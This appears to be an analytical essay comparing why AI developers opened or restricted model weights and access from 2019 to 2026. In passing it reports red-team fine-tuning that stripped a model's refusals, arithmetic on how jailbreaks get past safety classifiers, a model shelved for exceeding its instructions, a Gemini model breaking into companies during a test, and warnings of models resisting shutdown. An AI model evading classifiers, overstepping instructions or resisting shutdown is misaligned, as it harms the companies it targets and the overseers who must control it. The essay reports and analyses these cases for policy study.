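In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its work so freely. But he had already written in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published during its dispute with Elon Musk, that as the company got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, because it helped recruitment. OpenAI chose which emails to release, so the record is selective, but this one suggests that at least one founder had planned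 from the start to close later. Because this attitude dates from 2016, it was not a new norm in 2020, though it may explain why nobody in charge resisted the change.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for leaving out the model's size, training data and methods. OpenAI was already withholding its best weights, so the omission was not another reversal on weights. It is still evidence of motive, because Sutskever said in the same interview that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

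A company that wants to look responsible would rather list safety as its first reason. We might therefore give Sutskever's ranking a probability of 0.3 if competition was the main reason and 0.03 if safety was. That ratio of ten to one amounts to 10 decibels of evidence for competition. But the ranking concerns technical details in 2023, so it is probably weaker evidence about the GPT-3 decision three years earlier.

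### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed, and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. He said OpenAI would keep a smaller lead over its rivals than in previous years.

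The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition, although the phrase about history sounds like a changed norm. OpenAI had heard the arguments for openness since 2019, but in January DeepSeek was giving away R1, a model close to OpenAI's own. Norms may still have mattered, because R1 may have strengthened the position of staff who already wanted to publish. Finding a 2024 internal proposal to publish would make that much more likely.

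Altman announced at the end of March that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model within months. In June he postponed it until later in the summer. On 11 July he postponed it again with no new date, saying the company needed to run more safety tests because it couldn't take the weights back. Moonshot AI published its strong Kimi K2 model the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve a model that now looked less impressive.

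OpenAI did run unusual tests, which supports its account. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff, acting as an attacker might, trained the model to stop refusing and then to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The resulting model did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both subjects. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

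These tests suit open weights better than ordinary tests do because they cover what a downloader could do to the model. They also assess both whether the model is dangerous in itself and whether it adds much to what is already available. But the results are limited by the quality of OpenAI's attack, and someone with better training methods in 2026 could get more capability out of the same weights.

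OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025. It reported that the larger one nearly matched o4-mini, which it was still selling. OpenAI was therefore giving away a model close to o4-mini just as it replaced o4-mini with GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Government pressure came too late to have caused the decision. 世界新聞網's *中國開源AI下載量首度超車美國 主要由DeepSeek和通義千問包辦* reports that the Trump administration encouraged American companies to invest in open models and wrote this into its AI Action Plan. The plan came out in July 2025, almost four months after Altman's announcement, though it may have made OpenAI more eager to finish.

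| OpenAI's step | Effect on weights | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019, largest GPT-2 withheld | Tighter | Undetermined |
| May to November 2019, larger versions published | Looser | Staged release |
| June 2020, GPT-3 hosted only | Tighter | Rule change |
| March 2023, GPT-4's details withheld | None | Not a reversal on weights |
| August 2025, gpt-oss published | Looser | Rule change |

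OpenAI changed its rule when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, because it had released no language model weights since GPT-2, however safe the model. Low risk was still not enough for release under the new rule. GPT-3 was far weaker than gpt-oss and would surely have passed the same tests, but OpenAI didn't publish it with gpt-oss. A harm estimate can explain why OpenAI considered gpt-oss safe to release, but we need the pressure from rivals' free models to explain why it wanted to release any weights.

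### Meta's case for openness

Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to object to how the company had handled the release. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. Since Meta loosened its policy so soon after the senators' complaint, fear of regulation is a poor explanation for the change.

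Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. A company that large is no more likely than a small one to build a weapon, but it might compete with Meta, so this is decent evidence that Meta was thinking about its rivals when it set the terms.

In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version Zuckerberg called the first open model at the frontier. His accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), defended the release on commercial and safety grounds. He wrote that Apple had limited what Meta could build on Apple's phones, and he didn't want a rival to have the same power over AI. Meta didn't sell access to models, so publishing them cost it no revenue. He also expected several companies to stay close in capability, so releasing any one model would give up little advantage. On safety, he argued that outsiders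 could inspect open models, that institutions with more computing power could defend against small groups of attackers, and that harm should be measured against what people could already find online.

The letter's commercial reasons for publishing models depend on conditions that can change. They would no longer apply if Meta started selling models or developed one that rivals couldn't soon match. The safety reasons don't depend on Meta's business, though a new kind of danger could weaken them. Zuckerberg had acknowledged that possibility in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta wouldn't publish a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible.

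Regulation did affect Meta's terms in one case. From September 2024, Meta's licence for its models that handle images denied rights to people and companies based in the European Union, which Meta blamed on unpredictable European rules. The restriction follows the EU's legal border rather than a difference in risk, since a German user is no riskier than a Swiss one.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's position weakened in 2025. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April, and Meta then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. Chinese developers were also winning over users of open models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* (2025) reports more than 750 million downloads that year for Alibaba's Qwen models and 500 million for Llama, which had dominated in 2024.

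On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg qualified his position twice. In a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On a call with investors the same day, he said that some models had become too large for most people to use, and that Meta wrestled with whether sharing them mainly helped its competitors.

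Both statements may be true, but the second is better evidence of a commercial motive than the first is of a safety motive, because the public expects AI companies to express worry about safety anyway. The remark to investors would be stronger evidence if it had been made to a legislature, but it is specific and concerns the same decision.

Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, in April 2026 as a closed model. On 10 August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

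Meta may have decided by April to keep its strongest models closed and publish weaker ones. If so, the open release in August followed the same policy as Spark's closed release in April, and only Spark marks a change. Spark does seem to mark a change of policy, because in 2024 Meta had published the best model it had. Meta could reply that Spark met Zuckerberg's old condition for keeping a model closed, which was a qualitative change in ability. That condition is so vague that nobody could refute this claim without seeing the evaluations behind the decision.

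If openness at Meta now depends on how close a model is to the frontier, the pattern alone doesn't reveal the reason. A model well behind the frontier gives attackers little that they lack, and it gives competitors little too. The two motives come apart when a model is strong in one way and weak in another:

| Invented model | Hacking and biology | Ordinary business tasks | If risk decides | If rivalry decides |
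|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak | Excellent | Publish | Withhold |
| B | Strong | Poor | Withhold | Publish |

The relevant frontier also differs between risk and rivalry. Meta should compare a model with the best weights anyone can already download when assessing risk, and with its own best product and what competitors would pay for when assessing rivalry. Meta's decision to release or keep a model like A would be the most informative.

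On present evidence, rivalry explains Meta's change somewhat better, although Meta was a follower when it closed Spark, which doesn't fit the simple pattern of leaders closing their models and followers opening them. Meta's need for free models to complement its other products explains the change better than that pattern does. When Zuckerberg wrote his letter, Meta had to supply a strong free model itself if it wanted one to exist. By 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were supplying such models, so Meta could benefit from cheap AI without giving away its most expensive work. This doesn't explain Glimmer, unless Meta also wanted to win back developers or offer an American alternative to the Chinese models.

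The arrival of Wang and his team is another possible reason for closing Spark, because new staff can bring new norms. To separate their influence from the commercial motive, we would want to know whether people who had worked on Llama also favoured the decision, and what arguments they used.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists four areas in which the company will assess each model: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the best models of any kind. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the resulting levels:

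| Level | The model's ability | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Nothing further; it may host the model and publish the weights |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the global frontier | Analyse red lines, reduce the risk, get explicit approval, test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
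| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Show and document a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee gives the approval at L2, and that if DeepSeek can't show the margin at L3, it may delay the model, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

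Approval to host a model doesn't authorise DeepSeek to publish its weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model through its website and API while nobody outside the company could download it. Exame (2026) quotes the company's view that the question is usually which channel and conditions to choose for a release, rather than whether to release.

DeepSeek must also switch off its service-level filters when it tests models that it may release for download. These filters run on its servers and don't come with the weights, so testing the hosted version would reveal little about how the downloaded model behaves. OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by also retraining the model to make it more dangerous. An attacker could use further training to add abilities or remove refusals, and a test that only switched off the filters would miss this.

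Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70. Calder, the invented developer, adopts DeepSeek's levels for a model that scores 50:

| What happens | Strongest open | Global frontier | Level of Calder's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 70 | L2 |
| A rival publishes weights that score 55 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Instead, the best closed model turns out to have scored 48 | 40 | 48 | L3 |

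The same model needs no further review in the second row but may be unpublishable in the third, because the comparison is different even though the model is equally dangerous. L1 uses a very simple form of the marginal risk rule, so small steps by several companies can still add up to a large one. At L3, the red lines should provide a fixed limit. But the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion. Outsiders would find it hard to predict from that whether a particular model has enough margin.

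DeepSeek has not closed any model under the policy and says it remains committed to open weights. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) quotes the policy's stated aim of managing risks without treating openness itself as a risk.

Even so, this is a rule change. In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript spread in July. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the transcript to 李 and 温 (2026), as reported in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek would open even its strongest model because he could see no benefit in closing it. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) adds that DeepSeek wouldn't publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, is more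 cautious, saying that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open. DeepSeek would publish a frontier model under Liang's rule, whereas the December rule would require it to make a case for doing so, and that case might fail.

### Why DeepSeek changed its rule

At least six things happened between Liang's talk and the policy that could have influenced it:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Explanation it would support |
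|---|---|---|
| July | AI agents break into Hugging Face | Harm estimate |
| August | EU officials gain the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models | Regulation |
| August | Reuters reports Chinese ministry meetings on limiting advanced models | Regulation |
| September | A Chinese standards body updates its AI safety framework | Norms or regulation |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on model weights | Regulation |
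| 15 November | The consultation on the controls closes | Regulation |

With so many candidates, the timing alone can't pick out a cause, and the details of the policy are more useful.

The marginal-risk explanation fits DeepSeek's text very well. DeepSeek considers what its weights would add to those people can already download, assesses each dangerous ability separately, and treats hosting differently because it keeps control of the models it hosts. A model could lead the general rankings and still be at L1 in every risk area. A company worried about misuse would rate such a model this way, whereas a company worried about rivals would hesitate to give it away.

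We have no dated estimate that shifted between May and December. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the company had run such evaluations internally. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in DeepSeek's December 2025 documentation for its V3.2 model. If DeepSeek kept its results private, the harm explanation may be right, but outsiders can't confirm it. They also can't reject it for lack of evidence, because the company rarely published any.

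The most obvious alternative is China's draft export rules, in which the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring licences to export the weights and other core technology of large models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the rules would cover a model if its training took at least 10^26 computing operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as performance or usage. No DeepSeek model had more than 2 trillion parameters in October, though ChinaTalk thought it reasonable to expect that the next one would.

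The ministry gave safety as its reason for the controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who cited the risk that malicious groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promised easier procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Access through websites and APIs would also stay outside the controls, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

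DeepSeek's separate approvals for hosting and download resemble that distinction, and its "global frontier" resembles the ministry's third threshold. But the rest of the policy doesn't look like a response to the draft. The ministry counts parameters and computing operations, and DeepSeek uses neither measure. The ministry also restricts transfers abroad, while DeepSeek's limits would apply equally to someone downloading a model in Shanghai. As ChinaTalk points out, a company that only wanted to avoid the controls would have had reason to publish its next large model before they took effect.

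The Chinese government had not settled its requirements either. Exporters already had to register from 16 October, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) lists licensing model weights abroad among the cases that require registration. But in late November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of both the controls and the registration as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the controls a proposal on the day DeepSeek published its policy.

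It is more plausible that DeepSeek was anticipating regulation than complying with it. If DeepSeek expected officials to decide which open models deserve an automatic licence, a documented review of cyber and biological risks would help its case, even if officials had never asked for one. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* treats the ministry's meetings, which Reuters reported in August, as a plausible first step toward limits on open weights, but stresses that the report was inconclusive. Reuters reportedly named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the participants. A record that DeepSeek also attended, or that it sent officials a draft of its policy, would considerably strengthen the case that it was anticipating regulation.

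DeepSeek's four risk areas seem to come from the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code asks developers of the most capable models to assess cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's list is the same apart from the radiological and nuclear risks. Its policy also shares the code's terms "systemic risk" and "safety margin" and its use of risk tiers. DeepSeek might have worried about hacking and biology independently, but it is unlikely to have arrived at the same four headings and vocabulary on its own.

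DeepSeek could have borrowed from the code because it feared European officials or because the code had become the normal way to write such a policy. It is hard to tell which from the text. Special treatment for European users or a reference to the EU's AI Office would suggest that regulation was the reason. A policy that applies the same way everywhere is more consistent with a norm, but a company responding to regulation might also find one worldwide rule easier to run.

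Safety norms had been spreading in China for some time. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese companies' safety promises as converging with Western ones in January 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that a standards body under China's internet regulator released a framework that September covering the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The framework wasn't binding, but experts from universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it. Its third version, from September 2026, warned that the most powerful models could bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down, according to the Bulgarian article. The article describes DeepSeek's policy as a direct consequence of this change in attitude.

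That claim is too strong. The article also cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models. Chinese experts may have agreed by 2026 that developers ought to test for these risks, but most companies had not yet felt obliged to show that they did. In April, DeepSeek published its V4 model even though Alibaba had recently kept its own best model closed. Transpacifica read Alibaba's decision as company strategy.

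### Does DeepSeek gain by closing?

Liang told investors that open weights did not reduce DeepSeek's income, and his reasoning is easy to check. He prices access so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he said corresponds to about six times its cost. Anyone may host DeepSeek's models and compete with it, but he suggested that such a host might have twenty times DeepSeek's costs. If DeepSeek's cost is $1 for some amount of use, then:

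| DeepSeek's price | Other host's cost | Can the other host undercut it? |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $20 | No |
| $100 | $20 | Yes |

Open weights therefore cap DeepSeek's price at roughly what it would cost others to run the same model. As long as DeepSeek charges less than that, it loses few paying customers to other hosts. An analysis DeepSeek published in February 2025 gives some support to the first row. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites it as showing a 545% profit margin on R1's API, or a price of about 6.5 times cost. The figure of twenty is only Liang's illustration, and large cloud companies may well be more efficient.

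His argument leaves out customers who run the model on their own machines for privacy. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek earns nothing from them, and Inc. Russia expects that withholding the weights of its strongest models would make business customers more dependent on its hosted service. Some customers would switch to Alibaba's or Moonshot's open models instead. DeepSeek also had a new reason to care about revenue because it had just raised money for the first time, at a valuation of about $52 billion.

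The case that commercial interest explains the policy would be much stronger if DeepSeek withheld a model and then raised its price above what another host would have needed to charge. DeepSeek hasn't withheld a model, so we can't test this. For now, DeepSeek has given up little by following the policy, whatever its motive. Liang described the company as 12 to 18 months behind the United States in computing power, and a developer that stays behind the frontier in all four areas never reaches L3. The first DeepSeek model to reach L3 will provide far better evidence, especially if customers want its weights and a competitor has already published something similar.

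### The three companies compared

| Turn | Market position | New risk evidence | Government pressure | Change in norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019 | Research lab with no language product | A more fluent model, no known misuse | None known | Charter had foreseen less publishing |
| OpenAI publishes GPT-2, November 2019 | New profit-making arm | Little misuse found; others had copied the model | None known | Critics wanted openness |
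| OpenAI hosts GPT-3, June 2020 | Leader with a new product | Stronger model, uncertain uses | None known | Little; a founder had expected this in 2016 |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Leader facing strong free models | Worst-case tests found limited danger | Encouraged openness, after the decision | Altman regretted the old policy; staff disagreed |
| Meta opens Llama 2, July 2023 | Follower that sells advertising | The earlier model had leaked | Two senators objected | No clear change |
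| Meta closes Muse Spark, April 2026 | Follower after Llama 4 | General warnings from Zuckerberg | Encouraged openness | New research leadership |
| Meta publishes Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Chinese open models well established | Unclear | Zuckerberg wanted lower barriers | No clear change |
| DeepSeek adds conditions, December 2026 | Follower close to the frontier | Internal tests, unpublished | Draft Chinese controls; EU enforcement | Safety frameworks spreading in China |

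The comparison counts most against the idea that one norm spread through the industry. Zuckerberg announced that Meta would be more careful about open weights on 30 July 2025, and OpenAI published gpt-oss six days later. Neither a general belief that responsible companies don't publish weights nor a general return to openness can explain both decisions. American policy can't explain why the companies moved in opposite directions either, because both were under the same government, which was encouraging open models at the time.

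Regulation is a weak explanation for the main changes in OpenAI's and Meta's openness. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 soon after senators complained, and withheld those of Spark under an administration that favoured openness. Regulation remains a serious possible explanation for DeepSeek's decisions, though its policy's wording resembles European guidance more than the Chinese draft.

The simple competitive prediction, that leaders close their models and followers open them, also doesn't fit what happened. Meta was a follower but didn't publish Spark, and DeepSeek added conditions while it was still catching up. Competition explains more when we consider what each company wanted from its weights. OpenAI wanted to sell GPT-3, and five years later it wanted developers to have a free model that wasn't Chinese. Meta had wanted a free model to exist, and by 2026 others were providing several.

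A revised estimate of harm explains the November 2019 release well and DeepSeek's policy fairly well. For gpt-oss, it explains the tests and perhaps the delay, but not why OpenAI wanted to publish. Meta's two Muse releases are the hardest to judge, because Meta would be expected to publish the weaker model and keep the stronger one whether it was acting on an estimate of harm or trying not to help competitors.

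## Restricted access to models with strong hacking skills

A developer that hosts its models can change who has access to them after release, whereas Meta and DeepSeek cannot take back weights they have already published. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all changed who could use their strongest hosted models, largely because of how well those models could hack.

Hacking is an awkward skill to restrict because defenders need it too. A bank has to find the flaws in its software before it can repair them, and a model that can help it do so can also help a thief find them. A developer can vet users or use classifiers to limit what the model will answer. Anthropic relied on vetting in April and on classifiers for its public model in June.

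### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, according to an October post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to the roughly 40 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations working on cyber defence. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of Anthropic, says an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

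Anthropic had previously sold its best models to ordinary customers, so the April decision tightened access. We can't tell whether its criterion for granting access changed, because its safety policy had no formal threshold for hacking skills.

OpenAI criticised limits like these and then restricted its own cyber model. The press could fairly call this inconsistent, but OpenAI hadn't reduced anyone's existing access. Ordinary customers kept its general models, and its vetted programme was growing to thousands of people. Adding a restricted tier for a specialised model would be a reversal only if OpenAI had earlier promised that model to everyone.

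In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. On the same day, it restricted Claude Mythos 5, which had the same weights but fewer safeguards, to vetted Glasswing organisations. Because the weights were the same, the difference in access depended on the safeguards, which makes this unusually clear evidence about the criterion for release. The June release is therefore best classed as a changed result.

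The prices also count against the idea that Anthropic was profiting from exclusivity by then, since a company doing so would normally charge more for the restricted model. Business Standard's *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5, limits access to advanced Mythos model* lists both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Competition may still have influenced the date. OpenAI had a strong public model by May, and Anthropic had chosen hidden limits on AI research partly to launch sooner.

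The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) doubts that safeguards can meet this criterion. In *AI #173*, written during the government's June suspension of Fable, he argued that nobody can separate offensive from defensive coding so finely. He thought Anthropic could either stop blocking such requests or make Fable worse at coding generally. The classifier Anthropic added before Fable's return partly fits his argument because it also caught more routine coding.

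### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April and May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran models through a simulated attack with 32 steps. It tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview:

| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | General release at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Yes |

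Anthropic limited Mythos to a few dozen organisations while OpenAI sold anyone a model with the same score as the first Mythos checkpoint. If access should depend on hacking skill, one of the two companies seems to have made a mistake.

However, ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5. If two equally good models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The tests also don't establish that GPT-5.5 equalled the older checkpoint. GPT-5.5's score is about six times as likely if its true success rate was 30% as it is if the rate was 60%.

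A long attack also magnifies small differences in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completes 30% of its attempts would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that completes 60% would succeed 98.4% of the time. The second model makes fewer than half as many mistakes per step, but the difference would be hard to notice on any single step. One simulated attack is also a narrow measure, and Mythos may have been further ahead at something else, such as finding flaws nobody knew about.

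Even if the two models were about equally dangerous, safeguards could still justify different access, because a capability test measures only what the model can do, while an attacker also has to get past the classifiers. If an attack takes 32 requests and a classifier has only a 10% chance of catching each one, all 32 would get through about 3% of the time, which would cut a 30% success rate to about 1%. But this assumes that the classifier's failures are independent, and an attacker with one reliable jailbreak would get through every time.

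The companies also had different thresholds. GPT-5.5 can't have been rated above High for hacking, because OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a later model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework therefore allowed the release as long as the safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had no such rule for hacking and decided case by case. OpenAI's rule might have allowed a general release of Mythos Preview once adequate classifiers existed, and Anthropic did roughly that in June.

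Timing explains less of the difference between the two companies' decisions than it seems to. Anthropic faced an unfamiliar level of skill in February, while Mythos was already publicly known when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But ordinary attackers couldn't use Mythos, so its existence did little to lower the marginal risk of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had a larger effect on the risk of Mythos, because once GPT-5.5 was public, releasing Mythos with similar safeguards would have added less danger than before.

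Commercial position could also explain the difference. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the models back. As in the racing model, a company several months ahead can wait and still be ahead, while one that is behind has more reason to sell what it has.

These records would decide between the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
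|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | OpenAI's classifiers withstood expert attack in April, while Anthropic's did not | Both sets were equally strong in April |
| Thresholds | OpenAI's release file cites the High rating and its conditions | Executives chose the release date before the rating |
| Timing | Anthropic's risk estimate fell when GPT-5.5 came out | The estimate stayed the same |
| Commercial position | Sales forecasts or a shortage of chips appear in the release papers | Anthropic turned down profitable general sales with classifiers still unfinished |

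Based on public information, unfinished safeguards and the lack of an Anthropic threshold best explain the difference, because Anthropic put the same weights on general sale in June, once it had added classifiers. Commercial position could also explain that release, since Anthropic's public products faced a stronger rival by then.

### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it delayed the model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber functions.

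The result changed twice under the same published rule. In August, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. A new estimate of harm passes the hoop test as an explanation for the delay, because OpenAI reported the finding as it slowed down. Competition fails the test because no rival had just restricted a comparable model. Anthropic did briefly pause work on its new systems after the July incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, but it kept Fable 5 on sale. Both explanations pass for the September release, because OpenAI had new safeguards to cite and customers to keep.

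The pressure to keep them was visible that month. The Straits Times reports that on 22 September the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other, days after both chief executives had called for slower development. Fear of misuse doesn't explain why the launches came so close together.

OpenAI's next decision, on 28 September, was to halt the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a different danger. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Vetting customers and screening their requests with a classifier do little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions during legitimate work, so OpenAI had more reason to shelve this model than to limit who could use it.

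It is unclear whether OpenAI changed its rule in September. Its High and Critical ratings for hacking don't define how much unauthorised behaviour is too much, and a standard that vague could have led to either decision. Norms also remain a possible explanation, given the researchers' objections. OpenAI later sold GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary customers, as we would expect if it had fixed the fault. Test results for both versions on the same tasks would show whether it had.

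Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave access first to selected security workers. It had reason to be careful, having disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The model guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. KTVU reports that Google made the disclosure after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Google also signed the White House accord, which came one day before the Argon announcement, so regulation remains a possible explanation for the restricted access too.

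The date when Google widened access to Argon is uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon appeared. It is plausible that Google widened access to Argon in mid-October, but only Neon's date is firm. If Google set out the wider release in advance, Argon was a staged release and the change in access needs no further explanation.

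| Decision in 2026 | Classification | Passes its hoop test | Fails or has no known evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview, April | Undetermined | Harm estimate, competition (a lead to protect) | Regulation, norms |
| OpenAI restricts its cyber model | Not a reversal | Harm estimate, norms (Anthropic's example) | Regulation |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, June | Changed result | Harm estimate, competition | Norms, regulation |
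| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, August | Changed result | Harm estimate, regulation | Competition |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September | Changed result | Harm estimate, competition | Norms |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Undetermined | Harm estimate, norms | Competition |
| Google starts Argon narrowly, September | Undetermined | Harm estimate, regulation | Competition, norms |

The explanation that developers set access by estimated harm fits every case, but this adds little support because these companies test their models constantly. Stronger support comes from Fable and Mythos 5, where access followed the safeguards, and from Astra's delay, where OpenAI put off sales while its main rival kept selling Fable 5.

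### Anthropic's hold of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed two delays. Many headlines merged them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mainly describes a delay in *training* that model, and only the other delay changed anyone's access:

| | Hold on general release | Training delay |
|---|---|---|
| What it affects | New frontier models that Anthropic might otherwise sell to everyone | Pretraining of the next Claude model |
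| Stated reason | Better detection and prevention of misuse | Better protection of the weights, and better alignment |
| Length | Until the safeguards improve | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| What continues | Sale of existing models, including Fable 5.2 | Smaller-scale research |
| Access policy? | Yes, tighter | No |

Sources differ on how many models the hold covers. Scripps News says Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it delayed some of them. The company had released Fable 5.2 to the public only three weeks earlier.

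In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether they are willing "to hold it back when something looks wrong". He rejects a complete stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes it can be built safely. But he thinks AI is now improving so quickly that developers must slow down for safety work to keep pace.

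He also expects restraint to spread to other companies, in what he calls a "race to the top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to mention that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. His theory is partly about norms and partly about competition, because other companies copy the practice to hire people. If he is right, a costly restriction can benefit Anthropic commercially even though Anthropic didn't adopt it for that reason.

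The stated reason for the hold itself is narrower. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic postponed launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough against misuse.

One possible source for that judgement is an automated system for finding jailbreaks in Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed it on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. The system was meant to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting jailbreaks. Finishing this safeguards work early is compatible with the hold, because a better way of finding jailbreaks can make the same classifier look worse. If the system found serious weaknesses in October, that would supply the dated change in Anthropic's estimate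 that the harm explanation needs. But finding biological jailbreaks wouldn't by itself explain a hold based on hacking.

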